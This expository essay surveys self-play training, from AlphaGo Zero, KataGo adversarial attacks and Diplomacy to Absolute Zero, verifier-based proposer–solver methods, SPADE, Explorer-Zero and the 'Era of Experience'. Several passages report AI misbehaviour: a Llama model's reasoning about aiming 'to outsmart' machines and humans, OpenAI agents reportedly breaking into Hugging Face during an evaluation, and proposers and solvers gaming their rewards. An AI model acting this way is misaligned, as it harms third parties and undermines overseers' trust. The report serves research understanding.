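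StarCraft has exact rules, a definite winner and two players with opposed interests, so it formally meets all five conditions. A self-play program could still cycle through the same strategies without improving, or fail to find good ones at all, and DeepMind needed both the league and the human replays to prevent this. The ratings also don't show how well AlphaStar would do against people who could study it. It played under anonymous accounts, and Vinyals and colleagues note that their tests did not directly measure how vulnerable it was to repeated play by the same opponent.

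### Diplomacy and other people's conventions

The board game Diplomacy is a test case for what happens with more than two players. Seven powers compete for control of Europe, and everyone submits orders at the same time. A unit can move, hold its ground or support another unit's move. A unit rarely gets far without support, so players have to form temporary alliances. In the "no-press" version they can't talk, so they have to infer each other's intentions from their moves.

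Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained a program called DORA entirely by self-play in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*. They began with a two-player version of Diplomacy, France against Austria, that keeps the same map and orders. DORA beat leading human players in this version, with an average score of 87% over 26 games, or 78% after a correction for luck. Self-play could therefore handle the size of the game, in which a player often has more than 10²⁰ possible sets of orders each turn.

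With seven players, the results depended on who the other players were. Bakhtin and colleagues tested DORA against SearchBot, an earlier program whose training had started from human games. If all seven players were equally good, each would score 14.3% on average.

| One player | Six opponents | Score of the one player |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DORA from another training run | 7.5% |
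| DORA from another training run | DORA | 3.2% |
| Self-play program that started from human games | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| Self-play program that started from human games | DORA | 3.2% |

The two DORA runs used the same method and differed only in their random starting point, but each did badly among copies of the other, apparently because they had settled on different conventions. For example, two allied units may need to agree on which will attack and which will support. Either arrangement works, but if the two players follow different ones, both units attack or both wait to support. Within a training run, the copies always agree, so training gives the program no evidence that its choice was arbitrary.

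Seven-player Diplomacy is still zero-sum in the sense that the players divide a fixed total, but the guarantee doesn't hold with more than two players, because some of them can gain by coordinating against the rest. Self-play can still work without the guarantee. Bakhtin and colleagues point out that it worked well in six-player poker, where players have much less to gain from alliances.

Starting from human behaviour can also make up for the missing guarantee. The program in the table that started from human games did far better than DORA among human-like opponents. Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024), in *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, found a similar result with language models. After self-play on games, some of them cooperative, the models scored 14 to 17 times higher than before, and 2.5 to 6 times higher when they played with people. But these models had learned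 English from human text before their first game, so they shared the most important convention with their human partners.

### The gap in KataGo

Go meets all five conditions and has plenty of self-play data, so one would expect its programs to be close to unbeatable. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* tested this by training an adversary solely to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. The adversary learned by much the same method as AlphaGo Zero, except that it played a fixed copy of KataGo instead of itself. It could query KataGo's network for its move in any position, but couldn't see the network's weights. An untrained adversary would lose every game and learn little, so the researchers started it against early versions of KataGo and moved it to later ones as it improved.

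The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo's network without search by exploiting the scoring rules. It left stones in areas that KataGo had nearly secured, and KataGo passed without capturing them. When the adversary also passed, the game ended and those stones prevented KataGo from scoring the areas, although human players would have agreed that the stones were dead. The researchers then defeated this adversary completely by stopping KataGo from passing too early, and trained another.

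The new adversary exploited a real weakness in KataGo's play. It got KataGo to build a large ring of stones around a small group of the adversary's own, then surrounded the ring and captured it. KataGo's estimated chance of winning typically stayed above 99% for most of the game, and often didn't reflect the danger until one move before the capture. With 4,096 simulations a move, far more than it needs to beat any human, KataGo lost 97.3% of 1,000 games. With 10 million simulations a move, which would take over an hour on a good home computer, it still lost 72% of 50 games.

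Amateurs beat this adversary easily, because it plays Go badly apart from this one trick. So amateurs beat the adversary, the adversary beats KataGo, and KataGo beats amateurs, as in rock-paper-scissors. Earlier researchers had argued that such cycles should fade in games like Go as players get stronger. One of the researchers behind the adversary, a strong Go player, learned the trick from the game records and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time. He also won after giving the bot nine free stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would beat practically anyone.

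Self-play is a likely explanation. A program that plays itself has the same blind spot on both sides of the board. Neither side tries to capture a ring, because the network predicts that the attempt will fail, so the final score never exposes the mistake. Search doesn't help much, because it uses the same network to evaluate the positions it reaches. The theoretical guarantee applies to a policy that is right in every position, but training visits only a tiny fraction of positions, and the program's own play determines which ones.

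If this fully explained the weakness, training KataGo on positions with rings should fix it. In December 2022, KataGo's developer began starting a small share of its self-play games from such positions, and KataGo soon learned to beat the original adversary. But when the researchers trained the adversary further, it found a variation that won 47% of games at 4,096 simulations a move. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested three defences more thoroughly. They attacked later versions of KataGo that had trained on more rings. They put KataGo through nine rounds in which an adversary looked for new attacks and KataGo learned to stop them. They also trained a new program by self-play with a vision transformer, a different type of neural network, in case the usual type caused the weakness.

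| Program under attack | Simulations per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo, May 2023, some training on rings | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023, more training on rings | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024, still more | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
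| Vision transformer, no defence | 65,536 | 78% |

All the adversaries in the table used rings of some kind. Tseng and colleagues also found an unrelated weakness in the December 2023 version, which would give away two stones for no reason, after which a rule against repeating positions barred it from recapturing. An adversary that exploited this weakness won 91% of games at 512 simulations a move, after training with 6% as much computing power as KataGo, though it did less well against deeper search.

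The defences did increase the compute needed for an attack. One new adversary won 81% of games against the nine-round version at 512 simulations but only 4% at 4,096. But KataGo seems to have learned to defend against particular rings rather than rings in general. The new rings differed from the old ones in size and in the stones inside them, which hardly matters to a human player. A person can explain to a novice how to defend against all of them. Tseng and colleagues regard self-play as a likely remaining cause, since changing the type of network didn't help, but they cannot rule out a more general problem with neural networks. They suggest training against a varied population of opponents, as AlphaStar's league did.

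### What AlphaGo Zero was evidence for

When AlphaGo Zero appeared in October 2017, it revived a long-running argument between Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, and the economist Robin Hanson. They disagreed about "foom", the idea that a single AI system could improve so fast that it overtook the rest of the world. Hanson expected AI to advance as many companies slowly accumulated knowledge and specialised tools. Yudkowsky expected a few improvements in basic design to matter much more.

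In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky counted AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his side of the debate. It had a simpler design than its predecessor and played better, even though it discarded centuries of human Go knowledge. In about two years, Go programs went from never having come close to beating a professional to being far out of professionals' reach. A single laboratory achieved this without components from a wider market. Yudkowsky wrote that the progress was faster than even he expected, and that he lost money betting against it.

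Hanson replied that computer science has always produced simple, general tools, such as sorting algorithms and statistical regression, that outperform people at particular tasks. He saw AlphaGo Zero as one more such tool. In his view, systems that can do many different things need complex combinations of these tools, and one tool's success at one task is little evidence of how hard the combinations will be to build. The eventual complexity of the broadest and strongest systems would be better evidence. Some readers objected that the same neural-network methods had already worked for image recognition and Atari games, so Go was one of several successes.

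Both men were partly right about what the result showed. AlphaGo Zero is strong evidence that a simple method can overtake centuries of human effort within days when computation can substitute for data. Go met that condition unusually well, so the result is much weaker evidence of how fast a program could learn things it has to find out from the world.

Yudkowsky anticipated this objection. He conceded that Go is a closed system, but pointed out that people also had the complete rules and still needed centuries to learn what AlphaGo Zero learned in three days. His opponents could still argue that people have spent centuries gathering many facts about the world that are hard to learn however fast a machine thinks. He wanted anyone who held this view to write it down as an assumption and watch for evidence against it.

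## The view that the loop extends to whatever can be checked

A short piece of code could score any game AlphaGo Zero played, and programs can also check many things outside games. A computer can test software by running it, and a proof checker can go through a mathematical proof line by line. Many language model researchers expect such verifiers to provide the training signal that the final score provided in Go. On this view, the loop can extend to more domains as people find ways to check results in them.

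*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu et al., 2025) argues that models will have to write their own training problems, because experts can't keep producing good ones fast enough and a system more capable than people might learn little from problems people wrote. The paper adds that an environment, such as a program that runs code, should check the answers, because a learner can exploit a neural network trained to judge them. It suggests that the web, simulators or the real world could later serve as the environment. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen et al., 2026) says that in principle nothing limits what such a system can learn, but that existing systems level off.

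### From board games to verifiable rewards

The method reached language models in steps between 2017 and 2024. Anthony, Tian and Barber called it expert iteration in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (2017) and tested it on the board game Hex. AlphaGo Zero used essentially the same loop, in which the network learns to imitate a slow expert, the tree search.

A language model usually has no tree search, but many attempts and a verifier can take its place. If a model solves a problem in 10% of its attempts, it has an 81% chance of solving it at least once in 16 independent attempts, because 1 − 0.9¹⁶ ≈ 0.81. The verifier picks out the correct attempts, so the model and the verifier together form a policy improvement operator, as the network and its search did in AlphaGo Zero. Training on the correct attempts then makes the model more likely to succeed on its first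 try. If the model never solves the problem, there are no correct attempts to train on.

*STaR* (2022), by Eric Zelikman and colleagues, applied the loop to written reasoning. A model wrote out its reasoning for questions with known answers, trained on the reasoning that ended in the right answer, and repeated the process. For questions it got wrong, it was given the correct answer and generated reasoning that led to it. The method checked only the final answer, so bad reasoning that happened to end correctly also went into the training data.

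Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a name that dates from 2024, scores each of the model's attempts, usually 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Zhao and colleagues describe OpenAI's o1 as one of the first models to use this approach on a large scale. In early 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek showed with its R1 work that the training could start from a model that had only learned to predict text, with no examples of good reasoning to copy. People still supplied the questions and correct answers.

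In 2024, DeepMind's AlphaProof used a search like AlphaZero's to find proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. It practised on millions of ordinary mathematics problems that a language model had translated into Lean. AlphaProof and a separate geometry program together reached silver-medal standard at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. For the hardest problems, a language model wrote variants for AlphaProof to train on. Bailey and colleagues point out that this language model stayed fixed, so it did not learn which variants helped.

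### How Absolute Zero writes its own problems

In proposer–solver self-play, a proposer sets tasks and a solver attempts them. Absolute Zero trains a single language model in both roles. Each task consists of a program, an input, and the output the program gives for that input. Take a program that counts the different numbers in a list. For the input [3, 3, 5], its output is 2. Zhao and colleagues use three types of task:

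- In deduction, the solver gets the program and the input and has to predict the output.
- In abduction, it gets the program and the output and has to find an input that produces it. Here [1, 9] would be as good an answer as [3, 3, 5].
- In induction, it gets several inputs with their outputs and a short description, and has to write the program. It must also handle inputs it hasn't seen, so a program that merely recites the examples fails.

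For deduction and abduction, the proposer writes the program and the input, and Python runs the program to get the output, so the model can't train on a wrong answer of its own. The system also discards programs that crash, use certain risky packages or give different outputs on two runs.

AlphaGo Zero always had an opponent of its own strength, so the difficulty of its games rose as it improved. Nothing does this automatically when a model writes problems for itself, so Absolute Zero pays the proposer for finding the right difficulty. If s is the share of the solver's attempts that succeed, the proposer's reward is

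r = 1 − s, or 0 if s is 0 or 1

Suppose the solver attempts each task eight times. The proposer receives a reward of 0.875 for a task solved once, 0.5 for one solved four times, and 0.125 for one solved seven times. It receives nothing for a task the solver always or never solves, because the solver has little to learn from eight identical results.

Zhao and colleagues say that this rewards moderate difficulty most, yet the formula pays most for tasks the solver can only just solve. Chance reconciles the two. In eight attempts, the solver will usually fail every time at a task it solves 1% of the time, and the proposer will get nothing. If the solver's true success rate is p, the proposer's average reward is

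1 − p − (1 − p)⁸

This comes to about 0.07 when p is 1%, 0.65 when it is 26%, 0.50 when it is 50% and 0.10 when it is 90%. With eight attempts, the proposer therefore does best with tasks the solver gets right about a quarter of the time. As the solver improves, the proposer has to find harder tasks.

The researchers trained several open models this way, mostly from the Qwen2.5 series. The table shows average percentage scores on three coding and six mathematics benchmarks for models with 7 billion parameters (adjustable weights).

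| Model | Coding | Mathematics | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 52.0 | 27.5 | 39.8 |
| The same model after Absolute Zero | 55.2 | 38.4 | 46.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | 56.6 | 23.9 | 40.2 |
| The same model after Absolute Zero | 61.6 | 39.1 | 50.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 56.3 | 37.0 | 46.7 |
| CodeR1, trained on 12,000 curated coding problems | 61.3 | 33.5 | 47.4 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero, trained on 57,000 curated mathematics problems | 55.6 | 41.6 | 48.6 |

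The Coder model scored 1.8 points higher overall than the best earlier model trained on curated problems. It led because it did fairly well in both coding and mathematics, though several models trained on mathematics were better at mathematics. More strikingly, Absolute Zero raised the two models' mathematics scores by 10.9 and 15.2 points through practice on code alone, while models trained on curated coding problems gained an average of only 0.65 points in mathematics.

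Most of the gain didn't depend on training the proposer. When the researchers trained only the solver and just prompted the model to write problems, the plain Qwen model reached 45.4, compared with 46.8 for the full Absolute Zero method. Part of the improvement may be sharpening, in which a model gives its best existing answers more often. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which its developer had trained to follow instructions, already scored 46.7, nearly the same as the full method.

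The "zero" in the name refers to training problems. AlphaGo Zero started from random weights, whereas these models had already learned from a great deal of human text and code. Stronger models gained more. Overall scores rose by 5.7 points for a 3-billion-parameter Coder model and by 13.2 for a 14-billion-parameter one. Meta's weaker Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters, gained 3.2 points, compared with 4.5 from a method that used curated problems.

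Python checks only the model's programs and answers, so the reasoning before them can contain anything. While proposing a task, the Llama model wrote that the aim was "to outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". Zhao and colleagues concluded that such a system still needs human oversight, even if people no longer write its problems.

### Proofs in place of tests

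Programmers usually write unit tests, which check a program's output on chosen inputs. Most software has to work on far more inputs than anyone can test, so a program can pass every test and still be wrong. Self-play makes this worse because the solver trains on programs that pass and can learn to satisfy the tests instead of solving the problem.

*Propose, Solve, Verify* (Wilf, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) uses formal verification instead of tests. A proposer writes a specification, a mathematical statement of which inputs a program must accept and what must be true of its output. A solver writes the program and any proof it needs, and a tool called Verus checks the result. Any program Verus accepts meets its specification for every permitted input. Verus also rejects some correct programs, so the researchers trained the solver only on accepted programs and did not penalise it for rejected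 ones.

The loop began with 274 problems and a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters. The solver tried each problem ten times, and its success rate determined whether the problem counted as easy, medium, hard or impossible. The proposer then saw twelve labelled examples and had to write a new problem of a given difficulty. It only partly controlled the difficulty, as the solver succeeded in 55% of its attempts at problems meant to be easy and 36% at those meant to be hard.

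The table shows how often each method's first attempt succeeded on the original problems and on two collections that the solver had not trained on. AlphaVerus, an earlier method, gives a model 50 examples without training it. Expert iteration trains the model on verified solutions to the original problems but does not generate new problems.

| Method | Original problems | MBPP | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
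| AlphaVerus | 24.1% | 6.5% | 7.2% |
| Expert iteration | 34.5% | 11.0% | 11.0% |
| Propose, Solve, Verify | 65.6% | 25.3% | 16.2% |
| The same without checking solutions | 31.8% | 11.3% | 7.8% |

The bottom row is the most informative because it shows the effect of removing the verifier, which selected the solutions to train on. The proposer still invented new problems, but the solver trained on all its answers, right or wrong, and most of the benefit disappeared.

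Wilf and colleagues also report that their method was up to 9.6 times as good as a baseline, but this overstates the gain because the baseline was weak. The figure comes from training directly on the 78 MBPP problems, where self-play reached 36.8% and the baseline, expert iteration, reached 3.8%. Expert iteration did worse there than AlphaVerus with no training.

Repeating the loop also improved results. The solver reached 21.0% on the original problems when the proposer wrote 1,000 problems in a single round, and 42.3% when the proposer wrote the same number over five rounds with training in between. This is the experiment's closest parallel to AlphaGo Zero, since each improvement changed what the solver could learn in the next round.

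### Proposers that drift towards useless problems

Even with a perfect proof checker, a proposer can learn to write problems that are difficult but useless. Bailey and colleagues studied this by running self-play for much longer than earlier experiments had. They tried to solve as many as possible of 3,323 mathematics problems in Lean, using DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model already specialised in Lean proofs.

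Self-Guided Self-Play adds a third role, the Guide. For each problem the solver hasn't yet solved, the proposer writes a simpler, related one. The solver makes eight attempts at each, and Lean checks the proofs. The Guide scores the new problem from 0 to 1 for its relevance to the original and for how cleanly it is stated. The proposer's reward is this score multiplied by a difficulty score much like Absolute Zero's. For example, a problem solved in two of eight attempts typically gets 0.75 for difficulty. The reward is then about 0.68 if the Guide gives the problem 0.9, but 0.15 if the Guide gives it 0.2 for being convoluted.

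The researchers repeated the experiment without the Guide, and the proposer eventually began to write problems with conclusions of the form "A or B or C". Fewer than 10% of the original problems had such conclusions, but the share among invented problems rose to nearly 100%, and their conclusions became almost ten times as long. The solver could prove more of these problems than of those the Guide had approved, so it had more to train on, yet it solved fewer of the original problems. Lean had checked the proofs correctly. The fault was in the reward, which measured how hard a problem was and not whether solving it helped with anything else.

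This drift seems to have only slightly reduced the share of problems solved. From fitted curves, the researchers estimated that the system would eventually solve 67.1% of the problems with the Guide and 65.5% without it, and they treat differences below 1.1 points with caution. Showing the proposer the unsolved problems seems to have mattered more. When the proposer had neither these problems nor the Guide, the system did no better than ordinary reinforcement learning on the original problems. With a fixed proposer like AlphaProof's, it did somewhat better, but the solver soon mastered the kinds of problem this proposer wrote.

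With the full method, the 7-billion-parameter model eventually solved more of the problems than a 671-billion-parameter version. The comparison favours the smaller model, which had trained on these same problems and made 6.3 million attempts, or about 1,900 per original problem, while the larger model had four attempts at each. A fairer comparison is with the same small model trained by ordinary reinforcement learning. The estimated long-run solve rate was 7% higher with self-play.

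People also contributed to the result. The Guide was a fixed copy of the model, and the researchers wrote its instructions after reading many invented problems and noting their flaws. They expect harder mathematics will need a Guide that learns for itself which problems are useful.

### Widening what a program can check

Software repair is a natural next step, because tests can show whether a repair worked. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) describes a model that learns to insert bugs into software and to fix them. Some of the new bugs come from its own failed repairs. Training both roles worked better than training only the repair role on bugs from earlier rounds. *SWE-growth* (2026) points out that here too, a valid task isn't always useful. Its method picks tasks on which a teacher model does better than the learner.

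The zero-sum games in *SPIRAL* need no proposer, because the rules already supply a task and determine the winner. The paper's main claim is that playing these games also improves reasoning outside them. Wins can't confirm this, since a player can win by learning something useful only in that game, so the evidence has to come from separate tests.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SPADE*, tested this kind of transfer with games that the model wrote itself. As designer, the model writes a small game in Python, including how the game responds to each move and awards points. As player, it plays the game. The designer also writes a hint, and the player tries the game with and without it. In one example, the player's average score rose from 0.30 to 0.65 with the hint. A large difference suggests that the game is solvable but still beyond what the player can do alone. The designer's reward combines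 this difference with a bonus for games that the player wins about half the time.

The researchers trained Qwen models with 4, 8 and 30 billion parameters. The models' average scores on eight benchmarks, none of which was part of the training, rose by 5.2, 5.7 and 8.1 points. The largest model scored as follows, in per cent.

| Benchmark | Before | After SPADE |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics, AIME 2025 | 61.5 | 62.8 |
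| Competition mathematics, AIME 2026 | 73.5 | 74.4 |
| Graduate-level science questions | 70.4 | 75.8 |
| Programming problems | 43.2 | 47.3 |
| Mathematical puzzles | 45.0 | 63.3 |
| Algorithmic puzzles | 18.0 | 32.1 |
| Cognitive puzzles | 23.0 | 37.7 |
| Logic puzzles | 67.0 | 72.8 |

The four puzzle scores rose by an average of 13.2 points and the other four by 2.9. So the skills transferred, but mostly to tasks that resembled the games. In a second experiment, the model wrote simulated software tools and practised using them. It gained 13.9 points on the benchmark most like its practice tasks and 3.6 on the one least like them.

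SPADE also relied on human writing. The designer drew ideas for games from passages in 15,000 documents on mathematics and science. Without the documents, the designer at one point produced the same rotating-maze game 41 times in a row, and the average benchmark score fell from 58.3 to 53.5, about the same as the 53.0 that the model reached by training on a well-known fixed collection of environments.

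SPADE's verifier is weaker than Absolute Zero's in that the model writes the rules that award points, even though Python runs the games. Liu and colleagues check that a game runs, which doesn't show that it is accurate. If the model writes a physics game with a mistaken law of motion, the player earns points for applying the mistake. Practice in such a game could still improve general problem-solving, but it would make the player's world model less accurate about physics.

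*Explorer-Zero* (Liu, Belli and colleagues, 2026) used simulated worlds that people had built: a household, a set of science experiments, and AppWorld, a collection of everyday apps. The proposer explores a world and does something there, such as moving an apple to a table. It then describes what it did as a task and saves the resulting state of the world. The solver succeeds if it reaches the same state. The task must be possible, because the proposer has already done it.

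Long tasks create another problem, because a solver may fail every attempt and learn nothing. If it succeeds 5% of the time and makes eight attempts, all eight will fail 66% of the time. Explorer-Zero therefore also saves intermediate states and gives partial credit for reaching them. If half of the failed attempts reach no intermediate state, 30% reach one and 20% reach two, the chance that eight failed attempts all get the same credit is 0.5⁸ + 0.3⁸ + 0.2⁸, or about 0.4%, so the solver can nearly always learn which failures came closer.

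The table compares the share of tasks completed after self-play and after reinforcement learning on human-written tasks. The models had 4 billion parameters for the first two worlds and 30 billion for AppWorld.

| Training | Household | Science | AppWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.1% | 7.0% | 25.2% |
| Explorer-Zero | 85.1% | 42.9% | 59.7% |
| Human-written tasks | 95.7% | 49.6% | 62.7% |
| Explorer-Zero, then human-written tasks | 98.6% | 63.3% | 69.2% |

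Self-play came close to matching training on human-written tasks. The best results came from using self-play first and then training on human-written tasks, although this combination also involved more training. In the household world, Explorer-Zero did far better than R-Zero, which treats the solver's most common result as correct and completed 24.3% of tasks. But all the systems were trained and tested in the same simulated worlds, so these results don't show how well the skills would carry over to a real kitchen or email account.

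### Mathematics in 2026

FrontierMath is a collection of difficult maths problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, and Tier 4 contains the hardest. When Tier 4 appeared in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of it. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems, then solved the last problem that no AI system had solved before. Epoch declared the tier saturated, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

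On 6 October 2026, OpenAI went beyond problems with known answers. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, it published 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Many came with Lean proofs, which other mathematicians can check by computer. OpenAI warned that the results without formal proofs could contain errors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026). People have to check those results by reading the proofs, which is a lot of work for a collection this large.

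These results support the claim that models can become very capable in a field where a program can check their work, but they are much weaker evidence for self-play. A benchmark score doesn't show how a model learned, and a large laboratory can combine human writing, expert-written problems, invented problems and a lot of computation at answer time. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards could produce similar results on problems that people wrote, without a proposer.

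The experiments that directly measure the contribution of self-play used much smaller models, with 3 to 30 billion parameters. Invented problems seem to help most where there are few human-written ones. They more than doubled the success rate on one set of verified programs when the loop had only 274 problems to start from. The benefit was much smaller in Lean, where the solver already had thousands of problems to practise on.

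### What a verifier leaves out

A verifier checks a formal statement, but someone still has to make sure that the statement matches what people meant. Suppose a specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, and a formal verifier will correctly accept a proof that it does. The specification should also have required the output to contain the same items as the input. Formal verification covers the inputs that test cases leave out, but it can't detect a missing requirement.

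Mistakes of this kind are common. Bailey and colleagues began with 5,000 problems that a program had translated into Lean, and removed about a third because another language model judged that translation errors had made them impossible to prove. Experts make mistakes too, and Epoch's June 2026 revision of FrontierMath corrected errors in 42% of its problems. AlphaGo Zero did not have this problem, because the rules it used to score a game defined winning.

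Some important questions also have no formal statement that would settle them. A proof checker could confirm that closing the high street would raise sales in a certain model of shoppers, but not that the model is right. Using the real world as the environment, as Zhao and colleagues suggest, would solve this problem, but the solver could no longer make eight attempts and get the results within seconds.

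## The view that a learner must learn from the world itself

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, who introduced temporal-difference learning, think AI systems will have to use the real world as their environment even though learning there is slow. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they argue that a system should get most of its training data by acting and observing what happens.

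### The ceiling on human data

Language models learn mainly from what people have written. Silver and Sutton expect diminishing returns from this because developers have already used most of the best text, and because theorems, drugs and materials that no one has discovered aren't in any text.

Having people rate a model's answers doesn't remove the limit. Kahn (2026), in *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves*, illustrates this with AlphaGo's move 37. Human raters might have rated it a mistake, and a program trained on their ratings would then have learned to avoid it.

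In an interview with WIRED, Silver gave the example of a language model trained in a society where everyone believes the earth is flat. Every book and every rater would support the belief. A system that could run its own experiments might measure shadows in two distant cities at noon and get a result that didn't fit the belief. But if that society's ships had kept records of the stars, a careful reader could work out the earth's shape from those records alone.

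Silver and Sutton want agents to learn from one long stream of experience. A language model usually handles a short conversation and then starts afresh, whereas the health assistant they imagine would follow a person's sleep, exercise and diet for months and adjust its advice to the results. Its reward would come from measurements such as resting heart rate. Silver and Sutton also prefer feedback from people who have eaten a cake to an expert's rating of the recipe, because the expert is only predicting how the cake will taste.

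Someone still has to choose what to measure. An assistant rewarded for increasing a person's step count might encourage her to walk on an injured ankle. Silver and Sutton suggest that a neural network could combine many measurements into one reward and adjust the combination when the user is unhappy with the results. This would help with harm the user notices, such as a sore ankle, but not with harm that appears years later.

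World models are central to the plan, as The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup* points out. Before recommending a gym, the health assistant would predict how the person's heart rate and sleep would change if she joined. It would then compare the prediction with what happened and correct its model. This is the most direct way a machine could improve its picture of the world, because real outcomes show whether its predictions were right.

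TechRepublic's *Is ‘The Era of Experience’ Upon Us?* reports that Silver and Sutton date the start of this era to AlphaProof. AlphaProof began with about 100,000 human proofs and generated 100 million more by working with Lean. Researchers who want to extend the loop to whatever a program can check could also cite AlphaProof. The two views differ over subjects like health, where no program can work out the answer and someone has to observe it.

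### Ineffable Intelligence

Silver left DeepMind in January 2026 to pursue the idea at his own London company, Ineffable Intelligence. Writing for Sequoia, one of its investors, Huang and Lin say in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* that the company is building a "superlearner" that will discover all knowledge through its own experience, starting with basic motor skills. The plan is stricter than AlphaProof's because the system will not be pre-trained on human text or imitate human behaviour.

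The company raised $1.1 billion in April at a valuation of $5 billion. In June it chose Google Cloud to supply its computing, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*. In September it hired six people with the title of cofounder, three of whom had worked with Silver on AlphaStar. The company confirmed the hires but declined to say more, according to Kahn (2026) in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*.

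That leaves little to judge the idea by. In August 2026, when Ineffable had yet to produce a first result, the forecasting company FutureSearch gave a 33% chance that it would be in games or simulated environments, 18% in mathematics, and 5% in robotics, with a 23% chance of no result by the end of 2028. AlphaStar's agents barely learned to play StarCraft without human replays, which is a reason for caution about learning without human data. Ineffable also plans to train in simulations, which Silver was reluctant to describe to WIRED, so even the best-known advocate of learning from experience doesn't intend to get all of that experience from the real world.

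### The cost of real trials

AlphaGo Zero's first run produced 4.9 million games in three days, or about 19 a second. If each game were a day-long experiment, one laboratory running them in sequence would take about 13,400 years. Ten thousand laboratories working in parallel could finish in 16 months.

Running experiments in parallel doesn't help when each one depends on earlier results. AlphaGo Zero played in batches of 25,000 games so that each batch could use what the network had learned from earlier ones. Its first run took 196 batches. If a council had to wait a year to see how closing a high street affected sales, 196 rounds of learning would take 196 years, however many towns took part.

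Delay also makes the results harder to interpret, because so much else changes in the meantime. The council cannot reset the town either. Every game of Go starts from an empty board, but after a failed closure some shops have shut and their customers have gone elsewhere, so the next plan starts under different conditions.

Some mistakes do too much damage to risk making even once. At a 2025 panel discussion, the particle physicist Thea Klaeboe Åarrestad described how a person adjusts the magnets that steer protons around the Large Hadron Collider. A program could in principle learn the job by trial and error, but a wrong setting could send the beam into the wall and melt the pipe. Harris (2025) reports in *The pros and cons of reinforcement learning in physical science* that Kyle Cranmer, another physicist on the panel, expected the method to work well where experiments are fast and nearly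 free. Silver agreed that it suits areas where a system can learn from small mistakes to avoid big ones.

Trial and error on computers can also do damage outside the test. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation.

Silver and Sutton accept much of this. They note that new drugs will still need human trials, and suggest that the time these take could naturally slow AI's self-improvement. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture machines* gives an example of how AI can produce hypotheses faster without shortening the experiments needed to test them. An AI agent, Co-Scientist, took two days to propose how certain bacteria spread antibiotic resistance, and its first choice was a hypothesis that a London laboratory had spent most of a decade working to prove.

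But a learner may need far fewer trials than AlphaGo Zero did. In *DayDreamer*, Wu, Escontrela and colleagues (2022) had a four-legged robot learn to roll off its back, stand up and walk in about an hour, without a simulator or anyone setting it back on its feet. When the researchers pushed it, it learned within ten minutes to withstand the push or get back up. It learned this quickly because it fitted a model to its own movements and practiced mostly inside that model. The task was also forgiving, with feedback many times a second and falls that did little harm.

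### How MuZero learned its own rules

The robot's method points to the main reply to the cost objection: a learner can use its real experience to build a simulator, then practise in the simulator as much as it likes. MuZero is the closest example to AlphaGo Zero. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2020), in *Mastering Atari, Go, chess and shogi by planning with a learned model*, kept AlphaZero's tree search but removed the rules from it. In their place, MuZero learned three functions:

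- The representation function, s⁰ = h(o₁, …, oₜ), turns what the program has observed so far into a list of numbers, the hidden state.
- The dynamics function, (rᵏ, sᵏ) = g(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ), takes a hidden state and a move, and predicts the immediate reward and the next hidden state.
- The prediction function, (pᵏ, vᵏ) = f(sᵏ), gives move probabilities and a value for a hidden state, as AlphaGo Zero's network did for a position.

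Suppose MuZero is playing the counters game with five counters on the table. It applies h once to get a hidden state for the present position. To consider taking two counters, it applies g to that state and the move, which returns a new hidden state and a predicted reward of 0, because the game isn't over. It then applies f to the new state to estimate who will win. To look further ahead, it applies g again, still without making a move in the real game.

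For training, MuZero takes a short stretch of a game it has actually played. It applies h to the first position and then applies g five times, using the moves the players really made. At each step it compares its three predictions with the record:

l = Σ [ℓʳ(u, r) + ℓᵛ(z, v) + ℓᵖ(π, p)] + c‖θ‖²

The sum covers the starting position and the five steps after it. u is the game's actual reward, z is the final result (or, in Atari video games, an estimate based partly on later values), and π is the search's move probabilities. The three ℓ terms measure how far each prediction was from its target, and the last term again penalises large weights. Training adjusts all three functions together.

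The loss doesn't require a hidden state to match the board. In the counters game, the state after taking two from five needn't contain the number three, as long as f can predict the winner from it. This saves effort in a video game, where the model can ignore moving clouds in the background. It also makes the model a narrow world model, which is trained to predict rewards, values and good moves and might be unable to predict anything else about the same scene.

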